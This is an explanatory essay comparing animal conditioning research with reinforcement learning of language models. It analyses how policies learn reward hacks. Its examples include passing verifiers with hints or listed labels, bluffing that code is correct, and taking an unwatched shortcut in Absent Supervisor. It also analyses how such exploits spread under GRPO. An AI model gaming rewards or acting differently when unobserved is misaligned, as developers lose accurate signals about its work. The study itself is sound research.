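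The explanation fits some of the puzzles better than others. In Absent Supervisor, the base reward is wrong. The shortcut earns more when nobody is watching, so the reward would not favor the safe route even if a model discovered it. In Boat Race, a trained model that tried a lap would have gained little by switching. A much larger untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and earned an observed reward of about 24, compared with the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping back and forth.

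Island Navigation is the clearest case of too little exploration, because its observed reward already measures what the designer wants. The agent loses a point for each step, and the episode ends if it falls into the water. The smaller models learned to head straight for the water, since ending the episode quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. One training run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal and then scored close to the maximum. Trying more routes was enough in this case because the reward favoured the right one.

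Some of the failures may also occur because the model doesn't know the task. When the researchers told another large untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. That closes more than half the gap to Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48 without being told. Instructions clearly mattered a great deal for this model, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that they are not the main problem.

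### Reinforcing variability

Operant psychologists can counter overly uniform behaviour by rewarding variety itself. In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer let pigeons peck two keys in sequences of eight. A sequence earned grain only if it differed from each of the bird's most recent sequences, up to the last 50 in the strictest condition. There are 256 possible sequences, so a bird choosing keys at random would meet the strictest requirement about 82% of the time. The pigeons varied their sequences widely. They became much more repetitive when they received grain equally often regardless of variety, which shows that making the grain depend on variety had maintained it.

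The closest counterpart that Çağatan and Zhao tried was the bonus for randomness, but it rewarded uncertainty about the next word, whereas Page and Neuringer rewarded whole sequences that differed from earlier ones. A model can phrase its reasoning in many ways and still step back and forth on the same arrow. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the models needed to commit to a different route for many steps. Yang and colleagues describe methods that come closer to this by giving a model extra reward for novel attempts, but they warn that models may exploit these rewards too.

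More variety helps only if the signal favours the right behaviour once it appears. In Island Navigation, a reward for trying new routes could lead more models to the goal, but in Absent Supervisor it would mainly help them find the shortcut sooner. A trainer who rewards variety therefore needs to know which situation applies, and cannot tell from the observed reward alone.

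## Reinforcement schedules and how often an exploit pays

An exploit seldom earns a reward every time. An invented reference may go undetected by a reward model in one answer and lower the score of the next, and honest attempts at a hard problem often fail too. Operant psychologists have studied such intermittent reward for decades. A schedule of reinforcement is their term for the rule that determines which qualifying responses earn a reward.

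### The four basic schedules

Most of this research starts from four schedules that Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described in 1957. On a ratio schedule, reward depends only on how many responses the animal makes. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next response collects it. Either requirement can be fixed or vary unpredictably around an average. *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules* (Baum, 2025) describes the behaviour each schedule produces.

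| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every nth response | A pause after each reward, then a fast run |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that varies around an average | Very fast responding |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A pause after each reward, then a moderate rate |
| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies around an average | A moderate rate |

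Gambling is close to a variable-ratio schedule, since more bets bring more wins at unpredictable moments. Waiting for an email is more like a variable-interval schedule, because checking more often does not make the email arrive sooner.

Baum expresses this difference with feedback functions, which give the rate of reward R for each rate of responding B. For a variable-ratio schedule that requires N responses on average, and for a variable-interval schedule with an average interval t, they are

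variable ratio: R = B / N

variable interval: R = 1 / (t + a/B)

The constant a is 1 if responses come at random moments and larger if they come in bursts. With an average interval of one minute and a = 1, a pigeon that pecks 10 times a minute gets 0.91 rewards a minute, and one that pecks 100 times a minute gets 0.99. Pecking ten times as often brings 9% more food, while on a ratio schedule it would bring ten times as much.

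Unlike interval schedules, ratio schedules also break down when they require too many responses per reward. Responding becomes erratic and then stops, which psychologists call ratio strain. In the pigeon data that Baum presents, variable-ratio schedules kept the birds pecking only down to about 0.4 food deliveries a minute, while interval schedules kept them pecking at far lower rates of food delivery.

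Little of this applies directly to a language model that answers each prompt separately. It has no record of how long ago it last scored well, so nothing would make it pause after a reward, and it keeps answering even if it never receives one.

### Pauses that nobody asked for

Animals respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when both bring the same amount of food. Researchers show this by yoking pairs of animals, so that each reward one animal earns on a ratio schedule makes a reward available to its partner on an interval schedule. The partner gets food about as often but responds more slowly.

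One explanation is that interval schedules reward pausing. Suppose a reward becomes available with probability 1/60 in each second. A peck one second after the last one is rewarded 1.7% of the time, and a peck after a ten-second pause is rewarded about 15% of the time. On a ratio schedule, pausing does not change the odds. An interval schedule requires only a peck, but pecks are rewarded more often after long pauses, so the schedule may train the animal to pause.

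Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, tested this explanation with 36 rats. They used an unusual interval schedule that keeps the average time between rewards at a chosen value T without favouring long pauses. The computer measures the time t that the rat took over its last m pauses between lever presses, and gives the next press a probability of reward

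P = t / (T × m)

With m set to 50, a single long pause hardly changes P. Rats on this schedule pressed about as fast as the ratio-schedule rats they were yoked to. A third group, on an ordinary interval schedule with a similar rate of reward, pressed more slowly than both. Pauses that ended in reward were 3.3 seconds longer than the average pause in the third group, but shorter than average in the other two.

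The evidence is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest, because Pérez and colleagues seem to have counted three sessions from each rat as separate observations. An earlier experiment, in which rats pulled a chain, also found slower responding on the modified schedule than on a ratio schedule. Baum rejects the explanation, arguing that it cannot account for the high rates on ratio schedules and that it predicts far lower rates on interval schedules than animals show. He attributes the difference in overall rate to the two kinds of schedule selecting different units of activity. The experiment by Pérez and colleagues is still good evidence that rewarding pauses contributes to slow responding, even if other causes do too.

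Training by reward can change properties that the reward rule doesn't cover. A policy-gradient update, for example, makes the whole of a highly rewarded answer more likely. If a verifier checks only the final result of a calculation, but longer answers happen to be right more often, training will tend to make answers longer.

### Routines that fill the wait

Some schedules reward an animal only for waiting, such as one that required Skinner's pigeons to pause for three minutes. Animals are rarely idle while they wait. Between rewarded responses, they develop repeated chains of other actions, which psychologists call collateral behaviour.

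Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior*, trained 54 rats on a 90 cm treadmill with a sugar-water spout at the front. In each trial, the belt carried the rat backwards at 10 cm per second. To earn the full reward, the rat had to approach the spout just after 7 seconds. If it came too early, it had to keep running for up to 10 more seconds.

After about 15 sessions the rats reliably arrived just after the 7 seconds, most of them using the same routine. They waited near the spout for the belt to start, stood fairly still until it had carried them to the back wall, and then ran forward. The ride could take 7 or 8 seconds, so a rat that followed this routine did not need to judge the time. Fourteen of the 54 rats did not develop the routine, and they arrived earlier and less consistently.

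The researchers then changed the conditions so that the routine no longer fitted the wait:

- When the belt speed varied from trial to trial, trained rats kept to their routine and arrived too early on fast belts. Rats that had trained with varying speeds from the start were most accurate at about 11.5 cm per second, which suits the routine.
- When the wait was only 3.5 seconds, arrival times varied more in relation to the wait. They varied less in another group whose belt also ran twice as fast, so that the ride fitted the shorter wait.
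- Rats that had practised the 7-second wait on a stationary treadmill took as long as untrained rats to learn it on a moving one.

The routine is a good solution if the experimenter wants the rat to arrive after 7 seconds, but an exploit if the experimenter wants it to learn how long 7 seconds is. The rat behaves identically in both cases, so the experimenter can find out what it has learned only by changing something, such as speeding up the belt. The rats may have had no better method, since those trained from the start in conditions that ruled out the routine never became as accurate.

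Other experiments suggest that animals can use collateral behaviour to keep time. In *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration* (2014), Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues trained rodents to classify intervals by length. The animals' behaviour early in an interval often predicted how they would later classify it.

Language models can also earn reward without learning what the designer intended. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a task in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often list the label of each example instead, and the verifier accepts the list because it checks only those labels. Testing on new examples would expose this shortcut, as the faster belt did with the rats.

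### Choosing between two schedules

A learner that has found an exploit can choose between it and honest work. The nearest operant experiment gives a pigeon two keys, each with its own schedule. With two variable-interval schedules, pigeons divide their pecks between the keys, and in 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein described the proportions with the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

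B₁ and B₂ are the bird's rates of pecking on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reward it gets from them. If one key yields 40 rewards an hour and the other 10, the bird makes about 80% of its pecks on the first. The fit is often imperfect, and *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* notes that a more flexible version of the law frequently describes behaviour better.

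*Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* explains that dividing pecks between two keys makes sense on interval schedules because an available reward stays there until the animal collects it. Suppose a key's rewards become available at random moments, two minutes apart on average. If the bird ignores that key for two minutes, its next peck there has a 63% chance of being rewarded. The bird therefore benefits from occasionally pecking even the key with less frequent rewards.

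On ratio schedules, no reward builds up on a neglected key. If one key pays on a fraction v₁ of pecks and the other on a fraction v₂, then R₁ = v₁B₁ and R₂ = v₂B₂, and the matching law becomes

B₁ / B₂ = (v₁ / v₂) × (B₁ / B₂)

Unless v₁ and v₂ are equal, this can hold only if the bird abandons one key. The equation does not determine which, but Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported in 1975 that pigeons usually settled on the richer one.

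Pigeons earn fewer rewards than they could when one key has an interval schedule and the other a ratio schedule. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reprints the abstract of a 1979 experiment of this kind. The birds matched their share of responses on each key to the share of rewards it gave, and they earned about 60 fewer rewards an hour than the best they could have done.

A reward model resembles a pair of ratio schedules. It scores the hundredth flattering answer just as it scored the first, and no reward accumulates for honest answers while the policy is not producing them. A verifier with fixed rules works the same way. We should therefore expect a policy to move towards whichever kind of answer earns more reward, even if the difference is small.

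Developers can make an exploit earn less with use by adding a reward for novelty or by retraining the reward model as the exploit spreads. A mixture of behaviors may then earn the most reward. Developers can also keep the policy close to its starting point, which preserves some of its original mixture.

### An exploit with a small advantage

The speed at which the more rewarded behaviour takes over is a separate question. Suppose a policy can attempt a set of difficult coding problems honestly or use an exploit, such as code that returns likely test answers without computing them. Honest attempts pass the tests 20% of the time and the exploit passes 30% of the time. Each pass earns a reward of 1.

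Let p be the probability of the exploit. The average reward is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the exploit beats the average by 0.1 × (1 − p). By the earlier formula for a soft-max policy, the exploit's preference, or logit, therefore grows by

α × p(1 − p) × 0.1

at each update, and the honest attempt's logit falls by the same amount.

At p = 0.01 the exploit's growth is 0.00099α, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.025α, about 25 times as much. If α is 1, the exploit needs roughly 540 average updates to go from 1% to 50%. About 257 of them take it from 1% to 2%, another 217 to 10%, and only 66 from there to 50%. A developer who checks the policy after a few hundred updates could easily conclude that the exploit is too rare to matter.

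When training compares answers within groups, as GRPO does, it can favour one kind of answer over another only if a group contains both. The factor p(1 − p) reflects this. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that the average push from a group of n answers is (n − 1) × p(1 − p) times the difference in expected reward, when rewards are measured from the group's average and not divided by their spread. If 1% of answers use the exploit (p = 0.01), only about 8% of groups of eight contain it.

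Group sampling can also work against honest answers once an exploit is common. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group changes the policy without including a rare kind of correct answer. The same formula applies to honest answers among those that a verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts half of all answers, but only 2% of all answers are both honest and accepted, then 84% of groups of 8 will contain both accepted and rejected answers but no accepted honest one. The figure is 48% for groups of 2, which often produce no update, and 52% for groups of 32, which are more likely to include an accepted honest answer.

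### Paying less often

Suppose the developer now withholds half of all rewards at random. The honest attempt is then rewarded 10% of the time and the exploit 15%. The difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, so the exploit still becomes more frequent, but half as fast.

The updates also become noisier relative to the difference in reward rates. The difference between 20% and 30% reaches twice its standard error after about 150 attempts of each kind. This takes about 350 attempts of each kind for 10% and 15%, and about 1,950 for 2% and 3%. Thinning reward this way slows the learning of honest skills just as much, so it doesn't protect against exploits. Animals also differ from this simple policy because intermittent reward tends to make their habits last longer once reward stops.

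GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards partly offsets the effect of thinning. The division would exactly cancel a halving of every reward, but it makes up for only part of the loss when half of the rewards disappear at random. In large groups with p = 0.5, the push falls by about 35% instead of 50%.

In small groups, rare rewards also make training depend on occasional large updates towards whichever answers happened to be rewarded. If only one answer in 40 is rewarded, 82% of groups of eight contain no rewarded answer and so produce no update. When exactly one of the eight is rewarded, dividing by the group's standard deviation raises its advantage from 0.88 to 2.65.

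Dividing by the spread can change which option training favours on average, but only when rewards differ in size, which they do not in the coding example. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 0.8 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The sure option has the slightly higher average, 0.5 against 0.48. But in a group of two, with one sample of each option, the division turns any difference into +1 for the higher reward and −1 for the lower. The risky option gets the higher reward in 60% of these comparisons, so training favours it.

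### When honest work improves with practice

The coding example holds the two success rates fixed, but practice may make honest attempts succeed more often. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this using tasks in which a bluff is always rewarded. In one task, a model is given a Python function. It can call the function correct and get a reward b without any check, so calling a buggy function correct is the bluff. It can also call the function buggy and give an input on which it fails, which gets a reward r if a checker confirms the failure.

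If a fraction v of the honest attempts succeed, honesty pays better on average when

v × r / b > 1

They tested this threshold with two code models, with arithmetic problems where a model could answer "I don't know", and with logic puzzles. No run that started above the threshold ended in almost constant bluffing.

Below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the reward encouraged the model to improve. In some runs on the logic puzzles, a checker rewarded only valid honest answers. In others, a "lottery" rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so the two rewards had the same expected value at the start. There were nine matched pairs of these runs. With the checker, five runs stayed mostly honest or became so again, two ended in between, and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

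In four runs, the success rate of honest attempts started at 0.77, which was 95% of the threshold, and rose past the threshold to about 0.87. The share of attempts that were honest fell at first and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

A rare exploit spreads slowly at first, so honest attempts have time to improve. In the coding example, the exploit needs about 470 updates to reach 10%. If honest attempts pass more than 30% of the time by then, training starts to push away from the exploit. But a large reward for honesty can also make models worse at recognising correct programs. With r at three times the threshold, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after training, down from 80% and 74% before.

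### Random and systematic verifier errors

A verifier that makes errors at random is much like a thinned schedule. Suppose it reverses one verdict in ten, regardless of the answer. Wrong answers are then rewarded 10% of the time and right ones 90%. The difference between the two rates falls from 1 to 0.8, but right answers are still rewarded more often. More generally, if a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction g of right ones, the difference is 1 − f − g. Training favors wrong answers only if f and g add up to more than 1.

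Suppose that the verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase and judges all other answers correctly. If a tenth of the answers are wrong and contain that phrase, the verifier is right 90% of the time, just like the one with random errors. But it rewards these wrong answers every time, so a policy can learn to write the phrase, whereas it can't learn to trigger random errors. A systematic error therefore creates a separate contingency with its own response class.

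Accuracy does not distinguish the two kinds of error, and it changes during training. An error that affects 1% of answers at the start may affect most of them once the policy learns to trigger it.

### Two studies of faulty verifiers

Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about how much verifier errors matter. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and the largest also on legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a verifier decided which criteria an answer met. The researchers screened 52 models as possible verifiers and used 12 of them to train the Qwen3 models. Three stronger models then scored the trained Qwen3 models as "golden" judges.

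The 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 1 point out of 100 lower when trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B than with the best verifier tested. Using Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the golden judges would have. Choosing the cheapest reasonably accurate verifier cost even less, but the average gap was 2.7 points and reached 6.2 on the full set of medical questions.

A verifier's agreement with the golden judges, measured by F1 (where 1 is perfect agreement), predicted these results only loosely. One verifier with an F1 of 0.54 left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of about 0.76, but when it graded its own training, the policy also ended up below its starting level. Gemma 4 26B had about the same F1 and produced one of the best policies. The kind of error each verifier made may explain the difference, though Plesner and colleagues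 did not establish the cause.

They also cite their own earlier experiment with coding tests, in which they added random errors on purpose. Reversing up to 20% of the verdicts changed the average validation score by only about 1 point, as we would expect from the arithmetic for random errors.

Moya and colleagues asked when a fixed verifier with systematic errors makes a policy worse. They assume that it accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If it accepts a share A of all answers, and a share q of those are hacks, the share of correct answers is

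C = A × (1 − q)

Reward follows the acceptance rate, A, so it can rise while the rate of correct answers, C, falls. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% and the share of accepted answers that are hacks rises from 50% to 75%, correct answers fall from 30% to 20% of all answers. Moya and colleagues prove that this happens during training if and only if, at some moment, the shift towards hacks removes more correct answers than rising acceptance adds.

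They identify two forces that affect the hacked share. The first, hack bias, grows with that share because common hacks contribute more to each update. Suppose correct answers have a probability of 0.2 and hacks 0.3, and both always earn a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. In a simple softmax policy, the upward push on the logit is then 0.10 for correct answers and 0.15 for hacks, so hacks become more common relative to correct answers even though both earn the same reward.

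The other force is leakage, which occurs because a neural network uses the same parameters for many answers. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour hacks even more. Leakage can let a hack spread even if it begins as a minority, but it can also hold hacks back.

In small simulations, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. When the share was 10%, correctness improved along with reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

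Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always earned the reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

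If the model began with roughly the mixture it was fine-tuned on, the verifier was right about 70% of the time at the start and about 3% of the time at the end, although nobody had changed the verifier.

The two papers are compatible. Plesner and colleagues used ordinary verifiers and found that many of their errors did little harm in runs of about 100 steps. They did not run a dedicated test for reward hacking, and they measured agreement on a fixed set of answers rather than on the answers each trained policy later wrote. Their golden judges are also language models, so an exploit that fools both judge and verifier could look like an improvement. Moya and colleagues built a task with an easy, consistent exploit and taught it to the model beforehand. They show that such an exploit can ruin training, but they do not show how often developers will encounter one.

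Moya and colleagues also prove that whether a verifier has this problem cannot be determined from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and verdicts in it would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Someone has to check correctness another way. When the researchers supplied true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers and used them to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's answers to test prompts were correct, compared with 97.2% when they supplied labels for every accepted answer.

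## Superstitious conditioning and random rewards

Rewards can change behaviour even when they don't depend on what the learner does. Pigeons that are fed at regular intervals, whatever they are doing, soon develop stable habits, an effect psychologists call superstitious conditioning. Some language models also become much better at mathematics when their answers are rewarded at random.

### Food every 15 seconds

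In a classic 1948 experiment, reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day while a clock brought food within reach for five seconds at a time, usually every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

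Skinner explained these habits by accidental pairing. A bird becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared. If the next delivery comes soon enough, the bird will probably be repeating the same movement, and the second coincidence strengthens the habit further. Short intervals work best because during a long wait the bird does many other things and repeats the movement many times without food. A one-minute interval was much less effective than 15 seconds at starting a habit, although one bird kept up an established habit when Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes.

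Over many hours, one bird's habit changed from a sharp turn of the head to a hop from one foot to the other. When Skinner switched off the feeding clock, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. Free food brought the hop back, but after a second period without food, the bird began walking around the cage instead. We would expect a new response like this if both habits had arisen by coincidence.

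Skinner noted that a pigeon's behaviour just after a meal is fairly uniform, so delivering food every 15 seconds tends to reward whatever the bird usually does 15 seconds after eating. The behaviour is therefore correlated with the food, even though it does not cause it. Later writers often leave out this qualification.

### Shared habits instead of private rituals

If coincidence determines which habit a bird forms, different birds should form different habits. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, tested this by recording what pigeons did in every second between food deliveries. Four birds received food regardless of what they did, sometimes every 12 seconds and sometimes at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, for at least 60 sessions each. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour.

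Early in the wait, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, depending on the bird. Late in the wait, all four eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening until the food came. How much they pecked followed the chance of food quite closely. On the irregular schedule, for example, food never came between 13 and 21 seconds after the last meal, and two of the birds pecked a little less from about 12 to 17 seconds after it. Some of Skinner's rituals may have been the early kind of activity. Those activities seldom coincide with food, so food can hardly be what strengthens them.

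The way pecking developed is even harder to reconcile with accidental pairing. At first, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads inside the food opening, so that was the behaviour most often paired with food. *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* (Steele, 2019) reports that one of them did this more than 90% of the time during seven sessions. That bird then switched abruptly to pecking, which it had hardly done before. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that pigeons peck in anticipation of food because they peck at food itself, but they did not think this could explain every case.

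In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas reported nine experiments that compared both ideas with a third, that regular food triggers a range of the species' natural foraging behaviour. They used a larger chamber and delivered food every 15 seconds in most conditions. Their first four pigeons behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the food hopper, then returned to its wall and stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. None of them pecked the wall, which counts against an explanation based on pecking alone.

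Other experiments tested accidental pairing more directly, usually with four birds each:

- Timberlake and Lucas first rewarded two birds for pecking and two for turning, which gave these responses a head start in coinciding with free food. Both responses declined once the food was free.
- They stopped all food for 12 sessions and then restored it. The birds went back to stepping and bobbing at the wall, whereas Skinner's bird had picked up a new habit.
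- They withheld food whenever a bird was near the hopper wall, apart from a short grace period after each meal. All four birds developed the wall behaviour anyway, and one kept it up. In the other three it declined, and they stood back or circled instead, as earlier birds had done.
- They moved the hopper to the floor. Two birds then circled with their heads down, like pigeons searching the ground for seed, while the other two still spent part of the wait at a wall.

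The groups are small, but the results have held up in other birds. Fernandez and Timberlake (2020), in *Superstition revisited*, gave free food to male and female pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. They found only foraging behaviour typical of the species, and no individual rituals.

Skinner may have seen much the same behaviour as Timberlake and Lucas but described it differently. Both accounts include pendulum movements, steps and turns. Skinner picked out one striking movement per bird and did not systematically record when it occurred between food deliveries, so birds that behaved mostly alike could seem to have individual rituals.

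### What survives of Skinner's account

A bird's history of reward still affects what it does when food no longer depends on its behavior. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) showed this in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, using three pigeons and a response that none of them had made before. A computer tracked each bird's head with two cameras. The experimenters chose a spot 3 cm across, in the air near the back of the chamber and slightly above head height.

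With free food every 15 seconds, all three birds stayed near the hopper wall. They then learned to touch the invisible spot with their heads to earn food. When the food became free again, they combined the two patterns, moving towards the spot after eating and returning to the wall before the next delivery. Two birds were still doing this reliably in their last session, after 20 and 33 sessions of free food, and the third did it less consistently. Once food stopped altogether, both parts of the sequence disappeared.

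Other experimenters have found that pigeons trained to peck for food often continue, at a lower rate, after food no longer depends on pecking. Eldridge and colleagues also noted that the turning Timberlake and Lucas had trained never fell to zero. Free food can therefore help preserve a response that earlier reward established. Coincidence may be the reason, since a trip to the back of the chamber is always followed by food a few seconds later. There is much less evidence for Skinner's proposal that coincidence creates new habits.

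Pigeons can also tell, to some extent, whether they caused an event. In 1978 Peter Killeen let pigeons peck a lighted key that sometimes went dark because of a peck and sometimes because of a computer. The birds then chose one of two side keys to report, in effect, "I did it" or "I didn't", and were right 80% to 90% of the time. They favoured whichever report earned more food. In 2023 Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the experiment with six pigeons and three kinds of event, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* The birds were most accurate when a light went off, less accurate after a blackout and least accurate after food. They over-reported having caused an event only when they already favoured the key for that report. A bird that acts as if it controls the food may therefore be able to tell that it doesn't, and have some other reason for acting that way.

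### Free points and uncontrollable noise

People sometimes behave as Skinner expected. In 1987 the Japanese psychologist Koichi Ono placed 20 students, one at a time, in a booth with three levers and a points counter, and asked them to earn as many points as possible. A timer added points regardless of what they did. Many students pulled the levers in a pattern for a while, but only a few developed lasting rituals. One student got a point as she put her hand on the counter, and began touching other things in the booth. She later got a point as she jumped off the table, so she started jumping. Eventually she was jumping to touch the ceiling with a slipper. She stopped about 25 minutes into the session, perhaps because she was tired.

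No theory of foraging explains what the student did with the slipper, and the sequence of accidents fits Skinner's account well. But unlike Skinner's pigeons, which had no instructions, the student knew there were points to earn and was probably testing ideas about how to earn them.

Psychologists measure how much control a person really has by comparing two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome after a response) − P(outcome without a response)

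When reward does not depend on behaviour, ΔP is zero. To discover this, a person has to refrain from responding often enough to see what happens without a response. Suppose an unpleasant noise stops early on 75% of trials, whatever the person does. Someone who presses a button on 95 trials out of 100 will see about 71 apparent successes and have only five trials for comparison. In 1996 Helena Matute found that students who tried to stop such a noise responded at almost every opportunity and believed they had control. When she asked students to find out how much control they had, they responded less often and judged their control more accurately.

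People can judge ΔP to some extent. Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe an experiment in which students tapped a telegraph key that produced an outcome with various probabilities. The students' ratings of their own influence roughly followed those probabilities. But people are also more inclined to credit themselves when the outcome follows quickly, when they value it, or when the instructions suggest that they are in control. Neurofeedback has all of these features, which may be why most of the Warsaw students given sham feedback believed that it had helped them.

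### Animals that drifted away from their reward

A learner's natural behaviour can displace the rewarded behaviour even when the contingency is real. Keller and Marian Breland learned operant methods from Skinner and used them to train animals for shows, exhibits and advertisements. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

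One raccoon earned food for dropping coins into a metal box. It could deposit a single coin, though it was slow to let go. When the Brelands asked for two, it rubbed the coins together and dipped them into the box and out again, sometimes for minutes. This got worse over time, although rubbing never earned food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", and did so quickly at first. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and no longer got enough to eat in a day. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse.

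About a fifth of the chickens trained to peck a plastic capsule off a slide began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, which earned nothing. Breland and Breland saw similar failures in raccoons and pigs and called the pattern instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, pigs root, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects, so each animal had begun to treat an object associated with food as if it were food. Staddon and Simmelhag cite a controlled experiment that had a similar result, in which pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even though each peck cancelled the food that was due.

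The Brelands chose their examples from a long and mostly successful career, and they give no failure rates except for the chickens. Calling the behaviour "instinct" also labels it more than it explains it. Still, the pigs are strong evidence that reward does not always determine behaviour, because they could get food only by depositing the coins in the bank, yet they went hungry.

The Brelands thought Skinner's theory might account for one of their cases. They wanted chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, and more than half of the birds scratched vigorously at the platform while they waited. The Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" exhibit, in which one bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a day. But foraging seems a better explanation than coincidence, because so many of the chickens made the same movement, and chickens also use it to find food.

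A policy-gradient update has no comparable tendency. If dropping a coin lowered the reward, the update would make dropping it less likely. The closest equivalent is the limit developers often place on how far the policy moves from the original model. This limit favours behaviour from pretraining even where something else would score higher, but the effect does not grow with practice as the pigs' rooting did.

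### Why random rewards should teach a model nothing

On average, a policy-gradient update gains nothing from a reward that does not depend on the answer. If the reward R is independent of the answer y, the average of the product in the update rule is the product of the averages:

average of (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x) = (R̄ − b) × average of ∇ log π(y | x)

R̄ is the average reward and b a fixed baseline. The last factor is zero, because averaging over answers means weighting each one by its probability, and π times ∇ log π is just ∇π:

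Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no slope.

This also shows why Skinner's self-feeding loop does not arise on average in such a policy. Suppose the policy gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A over B. A will collect nine times as many random rewards as B, but each reward for A raises the log-odds by only 0.1 times the step size, while each reward for B lowers them by 0.9 times the step size. On average, the frequent small increases and the rare large decreases cancel exactly. A learner that strengthened the rewarded answer by the same amount each time would behave as Skinner described, because A's lead would keep growing.

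The result also holds for GRPO, in which the advantages within a group add up to zero. If coin tosses decide the rewards, every answer has the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because it divides every advantage in the group by the same number.

Random rewards can change a policy in a single run even when the average change across runs is zero. If A and B start at 50% each, with a step size of 1, a baseline of one half and a coin toss for each reward, the first updates each move the log-odds by about 0.25, up or down. After 16 updates, the log-odds will typically have drifted by about 1, which puts A at roughly 73% or 27%. The steps get smaller as one answer becomes more likely, so a policy that has drifted far to one side can stay there for a long time. Large batches average out most of this drift. A change that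 goes in the same direction in run after run must have another cause.

### Coin tosses that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Accuracy began at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding each answer with a probability of one half, regardless of its content, raised it by 21.4 points.

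The paper also tested rewards that depended on the answer but had little to do with its quality. Rewarding any answer that put something in the expected answer box produced a gain of 13.8 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution produced a gain of 24.1. The zero-average argument does not apply to these rewards, since a policy can learn to satisfy them. For random reward, probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 also worked, reaching similar final gains at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, because every advantage was zero.

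Most other models did not respond this way. With random reward, models from the Llama and OLMo families stayed roughly level or got worse, and smaller Qwen models improved less, or improved more slowly. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains mostly vanished on a 2025 mathematics competition whose problems were newer than the model, where rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

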